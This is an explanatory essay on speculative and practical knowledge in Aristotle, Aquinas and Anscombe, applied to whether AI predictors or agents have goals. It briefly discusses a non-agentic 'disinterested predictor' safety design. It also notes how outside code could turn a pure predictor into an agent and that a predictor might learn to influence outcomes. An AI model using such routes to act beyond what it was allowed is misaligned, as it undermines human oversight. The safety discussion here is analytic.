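# Why accurate belief alone does not move an agent: speculative and practical knowledge, and what it takes for an AI system to have a goal

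## The question: what is missing from a system that only knows

Speculative knowledge is judged by whether it matches how things already are. An astronomer's knowledge of an eclipse is speculative because whether she is right depends on what happens in the sky. Practical knowledge, such as a builder's knowledge of the house he is putting up, is directed to doing or making something. Aristotle drew the distinction and Thomas Aquinas developed it in the thirteenth century. In 1957 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe revived it in a narrower form, using "practical knowledge" for what an agent knows of her own intentional action.

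A person may know how the world is and what would follow from each thing she might do, and still have no inclination to do any of them. Philosophers disagree about what she lacks. Their disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence, where developers train some systems only to predict and others to act, and people argue over which of them, if any, have goals.

Suppose a system perfectly forecasts the height of a river as it passes a town. In a flood, opening a sluice gate upstream lets part of the river spill onto the meadows, which keeps the town dry. If the gate is shut, the river floods the town instead. For every hour ahead, the system forecasts the river's height with the gate open and with it shut. An engineer now connects the system to the motor that moves the gate.

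The forecasts do not determine which way the gate should go. A shopkeeper in the town and a farmer with hay on the meadows can read the same figures correctly, agree on all of them, and still want the gate in opposite positions. Adding forecasts of the cost of the damage, the number of sheep lost and the mood of the town council next spring would not settle the matter, because the two could agree on those as well.

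The engineer can finish the job with one line of code that opens the gate whenever the water is forecast to rise above the wall if the gate stays shut. If she reverses the comparison, the town will flood even though the forecasts are still perfect. Even a careless connection between forecast and gate creates a rule of this sort. If she simply lets the forecast height set the motor's voltage, the motor's wiring determines whether a high forecast opens the gate or shuts it.

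*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to the river forecaster on a far larger scale. The system would honestly predict what agents will do and what actions will lead to, without choosing its predictions to influence outcomes. The paper calls such a predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Separate code compares the predicted log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) if the system gives an answer with the log-odds if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the first exceeds the second by more than a threshold, α. Someone has to choose α, because even accurate predictions don't determine its right value. The proposal is a design with a mathematical argument for its safety, and nobody has yet built the full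 system. A later section discusses the objection that such a predictor might learn to influence outcomes anyway.

### Belief, desire, intention and goal

A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, and it is mistaken if the world is not that way. The philosopher Christian List defines belief in much this way in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He defines a desire as a state that represents a target state to be achieved, or ranks several such states. By this thin definition of belief, the river system has beliefs, whether or not it is conscious of them.

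In this literature, "desire" is used more broadly than in everyday speech, for any state that inclines its holder to bring something about, with or without feeling. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desire by its role of combining with belief to produce action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a standard formula: to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The formula includes belief because people can be disposed to do things they don't want to do. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to, and she isn't disposed to take actions because she believes they will make her stutter. A person who wants a mango goes to the fridge, goes to the shop or asks a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are.

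The formula is still not quite right. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving a certain way will produce a double fault, and that belief may make him serve that way, even though he very much wants to avoid one. Some philosophers respond by tying desire to pleasure, which implies that a machine that felt nothing could want nothing, whatever it did. The broad sense of desire leaves open whether such a machine could want something, so it is more useful for asking about machines.

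Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit, meaning which side is to change when mind and world disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperative ones. For example, "the river stays below the wall" could be a forecast or an instruction to a gatekeeper. If the river comes over the wall, the forecast is wrong and the forecaster should revise it. The instruction is no less correct, but the gatekeeper has failed to carry it out. Philosophers disagree about what this comparison literally means. Some read it as a claim about what ought to conform to what, and others as a claim about what tends to cause what.

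An intention is a settled commitment to do something, which is more than even the strongest desire to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) takes this point from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration, and serve as starting points for working out means. Suppose the river has two identical gates and opening either would save the town. The keeper doesn't want to open one more than the other, but she can still pick the left-hand gate. Once she has, she walks to the left and looks for the left-hand key, even though her desires are the same as before she chose.

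A goal is an outcome towards which a system directs its behaviour. Accounts differ on what more this requires, and a later section compares them. Having a goal may take less than having an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of activity, and places a spider's purposeful movement above involuntary behaviour but below intentional action.

### Three questions that people run together

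According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, a belief cannot move its holder to act without a desire. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* describes the theory roughly as the claim that motivation always requires desire. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a stricter version. He argues that an action needs a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other state of mind, and that reasoning can change what a person desires only if it starts from a desire.

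If "desire" means any state that inclines its holder to act, then it is close to true by definition that action needs a desire. The dispute is over whether a belief could itself be such a state, or could produce one unaided. Suppose the river system also outputs, accurately, that it would be best to open the gate. The gate will not move until someone writes a rule connecting that output to the motor. Hume's opponents can accept this about the machine but reply that a person who sincerely judges that opening the gate is best is already inclined to open it. Others suggest that a single state, called a "besire", might be both belief and desire.

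A separate question is how an agent knows what she is doing. The keeper winds the gate open by hand while a man watches from the bank. Both know that she is opening it, and he knows because he can see her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe and her contemporary Stuart Hampshire held that someone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it. Some of their successors treat this knowledge as a belief about one's own action. On another view, which may be Anscombe's own, it differs radically in kind from an observer's knowledge. With a sensor on the gate, the river system could track the gate's position as the man does, but it is much less clear whether it could have anything like the keeper's knowledge. A Humean could grant that the keeper's knowledge is special and still insist that a desire moved her to open the gate.

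Another question is whether finding knowledge in a system is ever evidence that it has goals. Suppose an inspector opens a machine of unknown purpose and finds superb forecasts of the river. The shopkeeper and the farmer could use the forecasts equally well, so the inspector seems to learn nothing from them about what the machine will bring about. But some definitions of belief tie it to desire. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes one from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. He also defines desire by reference to belief. If he is right, nothing can have beliefs without desires, so an inspector who finds real beliefs in the machine can conclude that it has desires too.

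That means either the river system wants something or its perfect forecasts are not beliefs. The thinner definition, on which representing the world is enough for belief, avoids this awkward choice by allowing for a believer that wants nothing. In line with this definition, List reports Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a system trained to predict text might come to have beliefs simply because accurate beliefs help with prediction. List also warns against confusing an indicator with a definition. A driving licence is good evidence that its owner can drive, but it is not the ability itself. Similarly, he argues, people's success in explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent is evidence of agency but does not define it.

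Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Hume claims only that knowledge does not supply goals, so a very knowledgeable system may still have them if it also has desires. Describing its own actions accurately is not enough for a system to intend them, since the man on the bank can describe the keeper's actions without intending them.

### The vocabulary of AI

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers first train it to predict text. The network receives a passage, usually written by people, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that it would have given a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a base model, which is a language model with no further training to follow instructions or earn reward. A predictor is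 any system trained only to make its outputs match data, which includes both base models and the river system.

The people who wrote the training text had goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for a non-agentic predictor, notes that a model may therefore infer that a certain type of person would have a certain goal and produce the words that enact it. The paper nevertheless classes a model trained only on the distribution of human text as not goal-directed.

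Reinforcement learning works differently. The system acts, and a computer program or a human judge scores the results with a number, the reward. Training searches for a policy, meaning a rule that gives the system's action for each situation it may meet, and it favours policies with a high expected total of reward. Rewards further in the future usually count for less, so the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

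r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Developers can write the scoring program by hand, or train a second network to predict how a person would rate the behaviour.

An engineer who used this method on the river could give a point for every hour the town stays dry and let training find a policy that turns rainfall and water-level readings into gate positions. She would not need forecasts, and the policy might work well without containing any explicit estimate of tomorrow's river level. If she gave points for dry hours on the meadows instead, the same procedure would produce a policy that served the farmer.

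The forecaster, by contrast, is a world model, the part or aspect of a system that represents how its surroundings are and how they respond to actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) defines the term similarly, but researchers use it in different ways. *Active Inference* (2026) cites a review by Ding and colleagues that separates models built to represent the mechanism of the external world from models built to predict its future states. A world model can also represent several possible futures. The Bayesian kind that *AI and World Models* (2026) describes answers a question with a set of possible answers and a probability for each. Language models may contain something similar. List cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found representations of places and dates inside such models and cautiously described them as basic ingredients of a world model.

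An agent program sends a language model a task and a description of the situation, then passes any command in the reply to a tool, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or the motor of a sluice gate. It adds the result to the description and calls the model again. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an early example from 2023, a simulated town in which each inhabitant is run by such a program. The program keeps a file of observations, plans and aims in ordinary English, which the model uses to plan the inhabitant's day. One inhabitant's file included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the program had that inhabitant go round the town inviting the neighbours.

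Such a program can turn a predictor into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could repeatedly ask a pure predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, and have outside code carry out the answers. In the river example, the code would ask which gate position a keeper loyal to the town would choose, then move the gate there.

### The answers on offer

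For Aristotle and Aquinas, the river system lacks an appetite for some end, from which thought about what to do could begin. Anscombe's work suggests that it lacks the knowledge an agent has of her own action in doing it, which is different in kind from any forecast. Humeans hold that it lacks a desire, though some of their opponents reply that a belief about what is good or what there is reason to do would be enough. In decision theory, the missing piece is a ranking of the possible outcomes. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett credit a system with desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Bengio and colleagues would say that the river system lacks a stake in outcomes, which they think AI systems acquire in training by imitating people and by earning reward for the effects of their outputs. The missing piece could also lie outside the predictor, in the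 program that queries it and acts on its answers.

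## Speculative and practical thought in Aristotle and Aquinas

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle claims that intellect by itself moves nothing (1139a35 in the standard Greek edition; English text in *ORIGINAL TEXT Nicomachean Ethics*, 2008, an online copy). He immediately makes an exception for practical intellect, which aims at an end, so thinking can lead to action only if the thinker is pursuing something.

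In the same chapter, Aristotle compares affirming and denying in thought to pursuing and avoiding in desire. He defines choice as desire that involves deliberation, so a good choice needs true reasoning and a right desire, and the desire must pursue what the reasoning affirms. Contemplative thought therefore only needs to be true to do well, while practical thought must also agree with right desire. This second standard, "practical truth", later interested Anscombe, whose own account of practical knowledge is discussed in a section below.

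Aristotle's arguments that intellect alone moves nothing are in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), Book III, chapters 9 and 10. He barely argues for the claim in the *Ethics*. J. A. Smith's translation of the *De Anima* chapters is on the website Classics in the History of Psychology.

### Why thought is not enough

In *De Anima*, Aristotle asks what makes an animal move from place to place, and he works by elimination. The power of nutrition can't be the cause, because plants have it and don't move around. Perception can't be the cause either, because many animals perceive but stay in one spot all their lives. If perception were enough, he thinks, nature would have given those animals organs for moving. That leaves mind and desire, and he gives four arguments against mind as the cause.

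The first concerns what speculative thought is about. An animal that moves from place to place is always pursuing or avoiding something, and speculative thought never deals with what to pursue or avoid. A geometer who proves a theorem about triangles has learnt nothing about where to go. An opponent could answer that the geometer is thinking about the wrong subject, and that thoughts about lions might move him.

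Aristotle argues that even when the mind thinks of something terrifying, it often gives no order to be afraid. The thinker's heart may jump, but he does not run. Aristotle returns to such cases in a later treatise on animal movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) explains that he counts a pounding heart as an involuntary movement, which involves awareness of an object but no desire. Thought can therefore move part of the body without making the whole animal go anywhere.

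Even when the mind does give an order, a person may not follow it, as when a man tells himself to leave the wine alone and then drinks it. Aristotle calls this moral weakness, and he takes it to show that people in this condition act on their desire and not on their judgement.

Finally, someone who has medical knowledge may not be healing anyone, so healing must need something besides the knowledge. This argument is weaker than the one about the wine, because a doctor who wants to heal may still be idle. She may have no patient, or she may not have noticed that the man in front of her has the disease she knows how to cure. Aristotle describes a similar gap in knowledge in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where a man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to produce health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. The drinker has no such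 gap, since he knows that there is wine in his cup.

After arguing that mind is not the cause of movement, Aristotle makes the same kind of argument about appetite. People who resist temptation want the thing they are resisting, yet they follow their reason. Appetite, like mind, sometimes fails to produce movement, so by the same reasoning it is not the cause either.

Aristotle resolves this difficulty by widening the notion of desire. His word is *orexis*, which Smith translates as "appetite" and many others as "desire". It covers the bodily appetite for pleasure, the spirited desire for honour, and wish, which is a rational desire for what one judges good. A woman who turns down the wine has an appetite for it but also wishes to stay sober, and she acts on the wish. A desire moves both her and the drinker. Aristotle adds that the mind is never found to produce movement without desire, though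 desire does sometimes produce movement against the mind's calculations.

The asymmetry depends on counting wish as a desire. Someone who thinks that reason alone can move people might say that the woman's "wish" is just her judgement. Aristotle places wish in the calculating part of the soul, and much of the later disagreement about his view concerns how much weight to give that placement.

### How the object of desire sets thought going

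Aristotle's positive account starts from the object of desire, the thing wanted. Someone who is cold wants to be warm. She works back from warmth to what would produce it, then to what would produce that, until she reaches something she can do now, such as opening a cupboard. Her action begins with this last step of her thinking. Her thinking is practical because it starts from an end she wants, and Aristotle says practical mind differs from speculative mind in its end.

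The object of desire has to seem good to the one who wants it, but it need not be good, which is why people can pursue things that harm them. It also has to be something that action could bring about. The *Nicomachean Ethics* notes that no one chooses to have sacked Troy, because no one deliberates about the past.

Aristotle fits this into a three-part scheme that he uses for every kind of motion. One thing causes motion without itself moving, a second moves and passes the motion on, and a third only receives it. In an animal, he says, the first is the good that it could achieve, the second is its desire, and the third is the animal itself. For example, a loaf on a table can cause a hungry man to walk towards it without itself moving.

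Aristotle writes that the object of desire causes motion by being "apprehended in thought or imagination", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the first mover, strictly speaking, is the animal's awareness of the object, not the object outside it. According to the entry, in the simplest cases the animal perceives something good or bad for its survival, and the perception is pleasant or painful. Its body heats or chills in response, which is the physical side of desire. The temperature change makes a gaseous substance near the heart expand or contract, which pulls on the tendons and moves the limbs. This physiology is obsolete, but it shows that Aristotle thought of desire as a physical link in a causal chain.

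### Reasoning that ends in an action

In chapter 7 of *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle asks why thinking is sometimes followed by action and sometimes not. He answers by comparing action with proof. A person who puts two premises together in a proof sees the conclusion at once, while in the practical case the person acts. Later writers call this second kind of reasoning the practical syllogism.

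His longest example involves a coat:

- I need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat.
- What I need I ought to make, and I need a coat, so I make a coat.

The man then works out what he must have before he can have the coat, and what he must have before that, and starts at once on the last thing he identifies. Aristotle divides the premises into two kinds, premises of the good and premises of the possible. "I need a covering" presents something as worth having, and "a coat is a covering" presents a way of getting it. In a shorter example without the planning, a thirsty man wants to drink, sees that this is drink, and drinks straight away.

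Aristotle says that the conclusion of practical reasoning is an action, so there is no gap between finishing the reasoning and starting to act. Someone who accepts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man needs nothing more to accept that Socrates is mortal. Similarly, the thirsty man who sees the cup does not have to conclude "I should drink" and then find a motive to do so, because the first premise already contains the motive. Aristotle adds the condition that nothing prevents the action, as tied hands would prevent a man from making a coat.

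The first line of the coat example ends in a thought, "I need a coat", and Aristotle says that the conclusion "I must make a coat" is an action, although it looks like another thought. Readers have disagreed about what he meant. The traditional view is that the practical syllogism describes how people deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a different view, that it is an analogy for how an animal's movement is triggered. On this reading, the first premise of another of Aristotle's examples, "Every man should walk", expresses a desire, "I am a man" expresses a piece of awareness, and the two together produce movement.

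The second reading fits the whole chapter better. Aristotle is explaining how animals in general move, and he thinks most of them cannot reason. He goes on to compare them with mechanical puppets that a tiny movement sets off. But the coat example does describe deliberation, which the encyclopedia entry treats as a more elaborate way for a human being to become aware of something that would satisfy a desire. On this account, that awareness triggers movement just as it does in the thirsty man.

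*De Anima* adds that one of the two premises is general and the other particular. The general premise is that a certain kind of person should do a certain kind of act. The particular premise is that this is such an act and I am such a person, and Aristotle thinks this premise really starts the movement. The idle doctor may have any number of general premises about fevers, but she can't act on them until she sees that this man has a fever.

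### Whether desire or intellect comes first

Some interpreters read the two kinds of premise as a desire and a belief, which would make Aristotle a forerunner of Hume, who held that reason alone cannot move us to act. Others, who can also cite passages from Aristotle, think he held that desire follows intellect.

In chapter 10 of *De Anima*, Aristotle concludes that a single faculty, desire, moves the animal. This is the plainest statement on the subject, and it supports those who put desire first. They can also cite the asymmetry between desire and mind, his remark that the object of desire stimulates practical thought, and the description of desire in *On the Motion of Animals* as the last or immediate cause of movement.

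But the same sentence of that treatise goes on to say that desire arises after perception, or after imagination and conception. This is the best text for those who put intellect first, if "intellect" covers every kind of awareness. They can also cite *De Anima*, which holds that no animal can have desires without imagination and that the higher faculty is by nature always the more authoritative, and the *Ethics*, where desire has to pursue what reasoning affirms.

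Much of this conflict disappears once we define "first". Awareness of the object comes first in the order of events, because nobody can want a drink she has no idea of. But awareness leads to movement only in a creature that desires what it is aware of. Aristotle can therefore hold both views without contradiction, and the three-part scheme combines them.

Scholars still dispute whether reasoning can give a person a new end or can only find means to ends she already has. Aristotle seems to limit it to finding means when he describes practical mind in *De Anima* as calculating means to an end. But his account of wish suggests that reasoning can also supply ends, since he places wish in the calculating part of the soul and calculation might therefore produce it, though he does not say outright that it does.

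The history of the text may explain some of the difficulty. Baker (2024), in *Nicomachean Revision in the 'Common Books'*, argues that the passage containing the line about intellect moving nothing was a note that Aristotle added later, and that his first editor put it in the wrong place. Book VI is one of three books that the *Nicomachean Ethics* shares with his *Eudemian Ethics*, and most scholars now think he wrote them for the *Eudemian Ethics* first. Baker observes that "virtue", "truth" and the Greek word for a thing's proper work recur in the lines around the note but never appear in its own eighteen lines. Without the note, the surrounding argument continues uninterrupted to its conclusion.

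According to Baker, Aristotle changed his mind between the two versions of the chapter about what makes thought practical. At first he distinguished practical from theoretical thought by their objects. Practical thought was about things that could be otherwise, and theoretical thought about things that could not. Later he distinguished them by their ends, as in *De Anima*. If Baker is right, the line about desire pursuing what reasoning affirms comes from the earlier version, and the line about intellect moving nothing comes from the later one. But Aristotle evidently meant the revised chapter to contain both. Most scholars accept the manuscript text, and Baker presents his reconstruction of the earlier version as speculative.

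### Aquinas on one intellect with two uses

Thomas Aquinas argues in his *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 79, article 11) that the speculative and practical intellects are one power of the mind, even if only practical thought moves anything. The article is available in English as *Whether the speculative and practical intellects are distinct powers?* from CCEL, an online library of Christian texts. He reasons that understanding is the same power whether or not a person means to act on what she understands, just as sight is the same power whether the coloured thing it perceives is a man, or is large or small. The intellect is speculative when it directs what it grasps only to the consideration of truth, and practical when it directs it to action.

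Aquinas considers the objection that speculative and practical intellect must be distinct because speculative intellect merely apprehends, while practical intellect moves. He replies that practical intellect moves us by directing us towards an action, not by carrying it out. Another objection is that speculative intellect deals with truth and practical intellect with good. He answers that practical intellect knows truth just as speculative intellect does, but directs that truth to action. On this account, someone could learn the dose of a medicine out of curiosity and later use the same fact to treat her child, without learning anything new about the medicine.

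The power to carry out the action comes from appetite. Robidoux (2021), in *Theoretical and Practical Acts of Reason in Aquinas*, cites Aquinas's commentary on *De Anima* for the view that the mind is a source of action only when joined to appetite. But Aquinas also held that nothing is willed unless it is first known. Robidoux explains that, for Aquinas, the will moves a person on the side of the subject, while the good that her intellect presents moves her on the side of the object. This is close to the separate roles of awareness and desire in Aristotle's three-part scheme.

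Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas lists three respects in which knowledge can be speculative (part I, question 14, article 16, CCEL's *Whether God has a speculative knowledge of things?*).

Aquinas says that knowledge may be speculative because of its object, if the knower could not make or do the thing known. Such knowledge is purely speculative, and his example is human knowledge of natural or divine things.

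Knowledge may be speculative in its manner even when it concerns something the knower could make. A builder might define what a house is, divide houses into kinds and consider what belongs to them in general. He is then analyzing the idea of a house, while building one requires him to think about how to give form to materials.

Knowledge may also be speculative in its end. Aquinas imagines a builder who has no intention of making a house but wants to know how it can be done. The builder's subject is practical, and so is his way of thinking about it, since he goes through the steps by which a house comes to be. Because his end is only to know, Aquinas classes his knowledge as partly speculative and partly practical. Aquinas calls knowledge practical without qualification only when the knower directs it to action.

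The builder may therefore have all the know-how he needs. He may know in what order to lay the foundations, raise the walls and put on the roof, and if he decides tomorrow to build, he can follow the same steps he has in mind today. He will then have an end for them to serve. Aristotle's first argument, that speculative thought never concerns anything practicable, would not apply to this builder, because he is thinking about how to build a house. Aristotle's argument about the fearful object comes closer to this case, because it allows someone to think of a thing that calls for action without his thought commanding him to act.

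Aquinas applies the same distinction to God. He holds that God knows how to make many things that God never makes, and that this knowledge is not practical as regards its end. God does not make evils either, but Aquinas holds that they still fall under God's practical knowledge because God permits, prevents or directs them, much as diseases fall under a doctor's practical knowledge because she cures them.

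Aristotle would probably have accepted the idle builder, since he too separates a skill from its use. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that in an art it is better to go wrong on purpose than by accident. A builder who deliberately puts up a crooked wall may still be an excellent builder. But Aristotle says the reverse about practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. If someone deliberately lives badly, her choice is evidence that she lacks this wisdom, not that she has it and declines to use it.

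## Anscombe: knowledge that brings about what it knows

Aquinas's idle builder knows how to build a house but isn't building one. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe asked how a builder who is already at work knows that he is building. She thought modern philosophers could not explain this because they assumed that knowledge always follows facts that already exist. She borrowed from Aquinas the idea of knowledge that is "the cause of what it understands". Medieval writers had mostly used this idea to explain how God knows the world he creates, but Anscombe applied it to human actions such as pumping water and buying groceries.

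### One list, two uses

A man goes round a town buying the things on his shopping list. A detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, their lists will be identical.

Suppose the shopper comes home with margarine, but his list and the detective's both have "butter" on them. The shopper bought the wrong thing, while the detective wrote down the wrong thing. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, quotes Anscombe's joke in which the shopper's wife points out the margarine. Her husband would hardly respond by changing the word on his list, though the detective ought to change it on his. A difference between list and basket is not always the shopper's mistake, since the shop may have run out of butter or he may have changed his mind. Anscombe means only the cases where the mismatch by itself amounts to a mistake.

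The shopper's purchases should match his list, whether his wife wrote it as an order or he wrote it to express his own intention. Nobody could tell his list from the detective's by reading them, because the difference lies in how each man uses his list. The detective might copy the shopper's list at breakfast and use it to predict the morning's purchases. If the shopper then picked up margarine by mistake, the detective would correct his copy, while the shopper, once he noticed, would go back to the shelf. Later philosophers developed the case into a general theory of direction of fit, which the next section examines.

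Anscombe uses the lists to contrast the detective's speculative knowledge of what the shopper is doing with the shopper's own practical knowledge. If the shopper thinks "I'm buying butter" while holding margarine, she says the mistake is in his performance and not in his judgement, a remark she credits to Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus. Schwenkler argues that the shopper still does not know that he is buying butter, because what he thinks is false and nobody can know a falsehood. He points out that Anscombe herself calls such statements untrue. Her remark is about what the shopper should correct, which is his action.

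### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who replies "I didn't know I was ringing the bell" rejects the question, so she was not ringing it intentionally. If she replies "For no particular reason", she accepts the question, and her action still counts as intentional. Giving a cause does not by itself answer the question. A man who says he knocked over a cup because a face at the window made him jump has explained the accident, but he had no reason for knocking it over.

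In her main example, a man works the handle of a pump that fills a house's water tank. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house are party leaders who are exterminating the Jews. The man knows all this. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people in the house. These answers describe a single action in several ways, and he does what each one describes in order to do what the next describes.

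The action also has descriptions that do not belong in this series. His moving arm casts a face-like shadow on a rockery. He may notice the shadow, but he isn't moving his arm to make it. Anscombe concludes that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others.

The man might lie and say that he only wanted to fill the tank. Anscombe suggests telling him that the poison is old and won't work, and watching how he reacts. The test can fail, because he may hide his disappointment or give up the plan on the spot. But it shows that trying to poison the house involves looking for fresh poison when the old poison won't work, whereas a man who is just doing his job will carry on pumping.

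The answers to "Why?" give Aristotle's practical reasoning in reverse order, from what the man is doing to the end he wants. Anscombe thinks this order of means and ends is in the action itself for as long as it lasts, whether or not he reasoned it through before he started.

### How knowledge can be a cause

Schwenkler explains the idea of knowledge as a cause using the example of a woman called Vashti, who is moving her hand, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and preparing her daughter's breakfast, all at once and all intentionally. She is moving her hand because she is cracking an egg, and cracking an egg because she is making a soufflé. This "because" differs from the one in "the tree fell because an axe struck it", since the soufflé does not yet exist and so can't physically move her hand.

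On a common reading of Anscombe, Vashti's knowledge of what she is doing is the formal cause of her action. A formal cause, in Aristotle's sense, makes some material the thing it is, as a certain arrangement makes a heap of bricks a house. The axe is an efficient cause, something that produces a change. Schwenkler argues that if we take away Vashti's knowledge but leave every movement of her hand, we can no longer say what she is cooking. Someone moving in that way could be making an omelette, or making lunch. Anscombe compares an action to writing on a blackboard, where the chalk marks would not be a sentence if nobody could mean anything by them.

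But knowledge could give an action its form in this way without affecting how anyone moves. Anscombe mentions an example of Wittgenstein's in which leaves blowing in the wind say to themselves "Now I'll go this way" and "Now I'll go that way". Their thoughts always match their movements, but they would move the same way without the thoughts.

Schwenkler therefore adds that an agent's knowledge must guide what she does. A shopper who means to buy butter will put a packet in his basket if he thinks it is butter, and will put it back if he then sees that it is margarine, unless he changes his plan. A man who took the packet off the shelf just to find out what it was would instead revise his belief about it. Schwenkler finds this aim of producing something in Aquinas's account of practical knowledge and thinks Anscombe took it from there. Vashti also knows, and needs to know, that the thing in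 her hand is an egg, but this knowledge is speculative because she cannot make it an egg.

Scholars disagree about how much of this is Anscombe's own view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads her as meaning a formal cause and not an efficient one, while *Practical Knowledge*, a book chapter on the relevant part of *Intention*, argues that she meant both. On either reading, the account has to include guidance, because without it the leaves would have as much practical knowledge as Vashti.

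### What it is to want something

A series of "Why?" questions ends with something the person wants. Anscombe says that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". Her example is a dog that smells meat behind a door and scratches and snuffles along the bottom of the door. The dog moves towards the meat and has some awareness that it is there. This sense of wanting excludes idle wishes but covers more than appetite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that anyone who intends to do something wants to do it in this sense, even if she acts reluctantly and out of duty.

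Human beings can also say what they want, and Anscombe thinks this limits what they can intelligibly claim to want. Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it. His listener will try to work out what might appeal to him about it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or he enjoys the smell, or he would like to have something of his own. If he rejects every suggestion, the listener can no longer understand what he means by saying he wants it.

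*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes the two conditions Anscombe draws from such cases. A person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that aspect must really be one of the many forms of good. He may still be wrong that the thing he wants has it. If the man wants the mud because he believes it will cure his rheumatism, he is probably mistaken, but we understand him because relief from pain is a real good.

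Under these conditions, a person can still believe that something is good without wanting it. Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), credits Anscombe with observing that if judging sweet things desirable always led people to act, they would eat every sweet thing within reach. The example of the man with the saucer shows only that a person who wants something must be able to see some good in it. We might still wonder whether he wants the mud without seeing any good in it, particularly if he went to great trouble to get some. He would then show Anscombe's primitive sign of wanting but fail her test of intelligibility.

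### Does an agent always know what she is doing?

Anscombe claims that people know what they are intentionally doing, and that they know it without observation. Her easiest example of such knowledge is the position of one's own limbs, which people can usually give without looking. Some philosophers have suggested that agents know their actions by feeling their bodies move. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, replies that such feedback takes roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, and that a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she starts. The teacher also knows that she is writing a sentence without knowing which muscles she is using, and she could not tell from any feeling in them which sentence it is.

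But people act on things well beyond their own bodies. Davidson imagines a man who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He isn't at all confident that he is pressing hard enough for the writing to reach the last page. If he is, he is making ten copies intentionally, but he does not know or even believe that he is making them.

One reply is that he isn't making ten copies intentionally, because he is too unsure of success. Schwenkler reasonably finds this unintuitive. People can do difficult things on purpose without being sure they are succeeding, as when a beginner sinks a long putt.

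Michael Thompson, whose reply Schwenkler discusses, thinks Davidson has left out how people ordinarily make copies. The man writes, checks the pages, and if only the top few are legible, he takes those away and starts again on the rest. Even if he needs five rounds, from the first stroke on he is making ten copies and knows it. "He is making ten copies" can be true before any copy exists, just as "she is crossing the road" can be true of someone who never reaches the other side. This reply works well if the man has plenty of paper and time, but less well if he gets only one try.

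Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, describes several ways others have weakened Anscombe's claim: the agent knows only her intention, or only what she is trying to do, or at least has some true beliefs about what she is doing. Özaltun thinks these versions give up too much. Opening a window consists in making the window open, so someone who knows that she is opening it must know something about the window as well as about her own mind. Özaltun argues that if we separate what an agent knows from what happens, we can no longer understand how events outside her body can be things she does.

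Özaltun defends the full claim with Anscombe's example of a man who directs the construction of a building that he can't see and gets no reports about. He only gives orders, and he must imagine each stage in enough detail to know what to order next. Anscombe admits that this would take a superhuman imagination. Özaltun argues that the man is the builder, even though he never touches a brick, because his orders determine what the workmen do and in what sequence. His knowledge comes before the building and could not have come from looking at it.

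The example helps explain how someone could know about distant events without observing them, but it does not show that every agent is in this position. If the workmen went home at noon, the director would keep giving orders and be wrong about what was happening.

Schwenkler uses the man at the pump to argue that agents sometimes act intentionally without knowing it. Suppose there are two identical pumps, only one of which supplies the party leaders' house, and the man happens to have noticed only the right one. His belief that he is filling their tank is true by luck, so he doesn't know it, but he is still filling the tank intentionally. In a second case, the man has a gauge that shows the level of poison in the tank, and he uses it to see that he is succeeding and to keep his action on course. Schwenkler calls this knowledge practical even though it rests on observation. He thinks Anscombe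 made human agents too much like God, whose knowledge is enough to bring about what he knows, whereas people depend on things that can fail, such as pipes that can leak.

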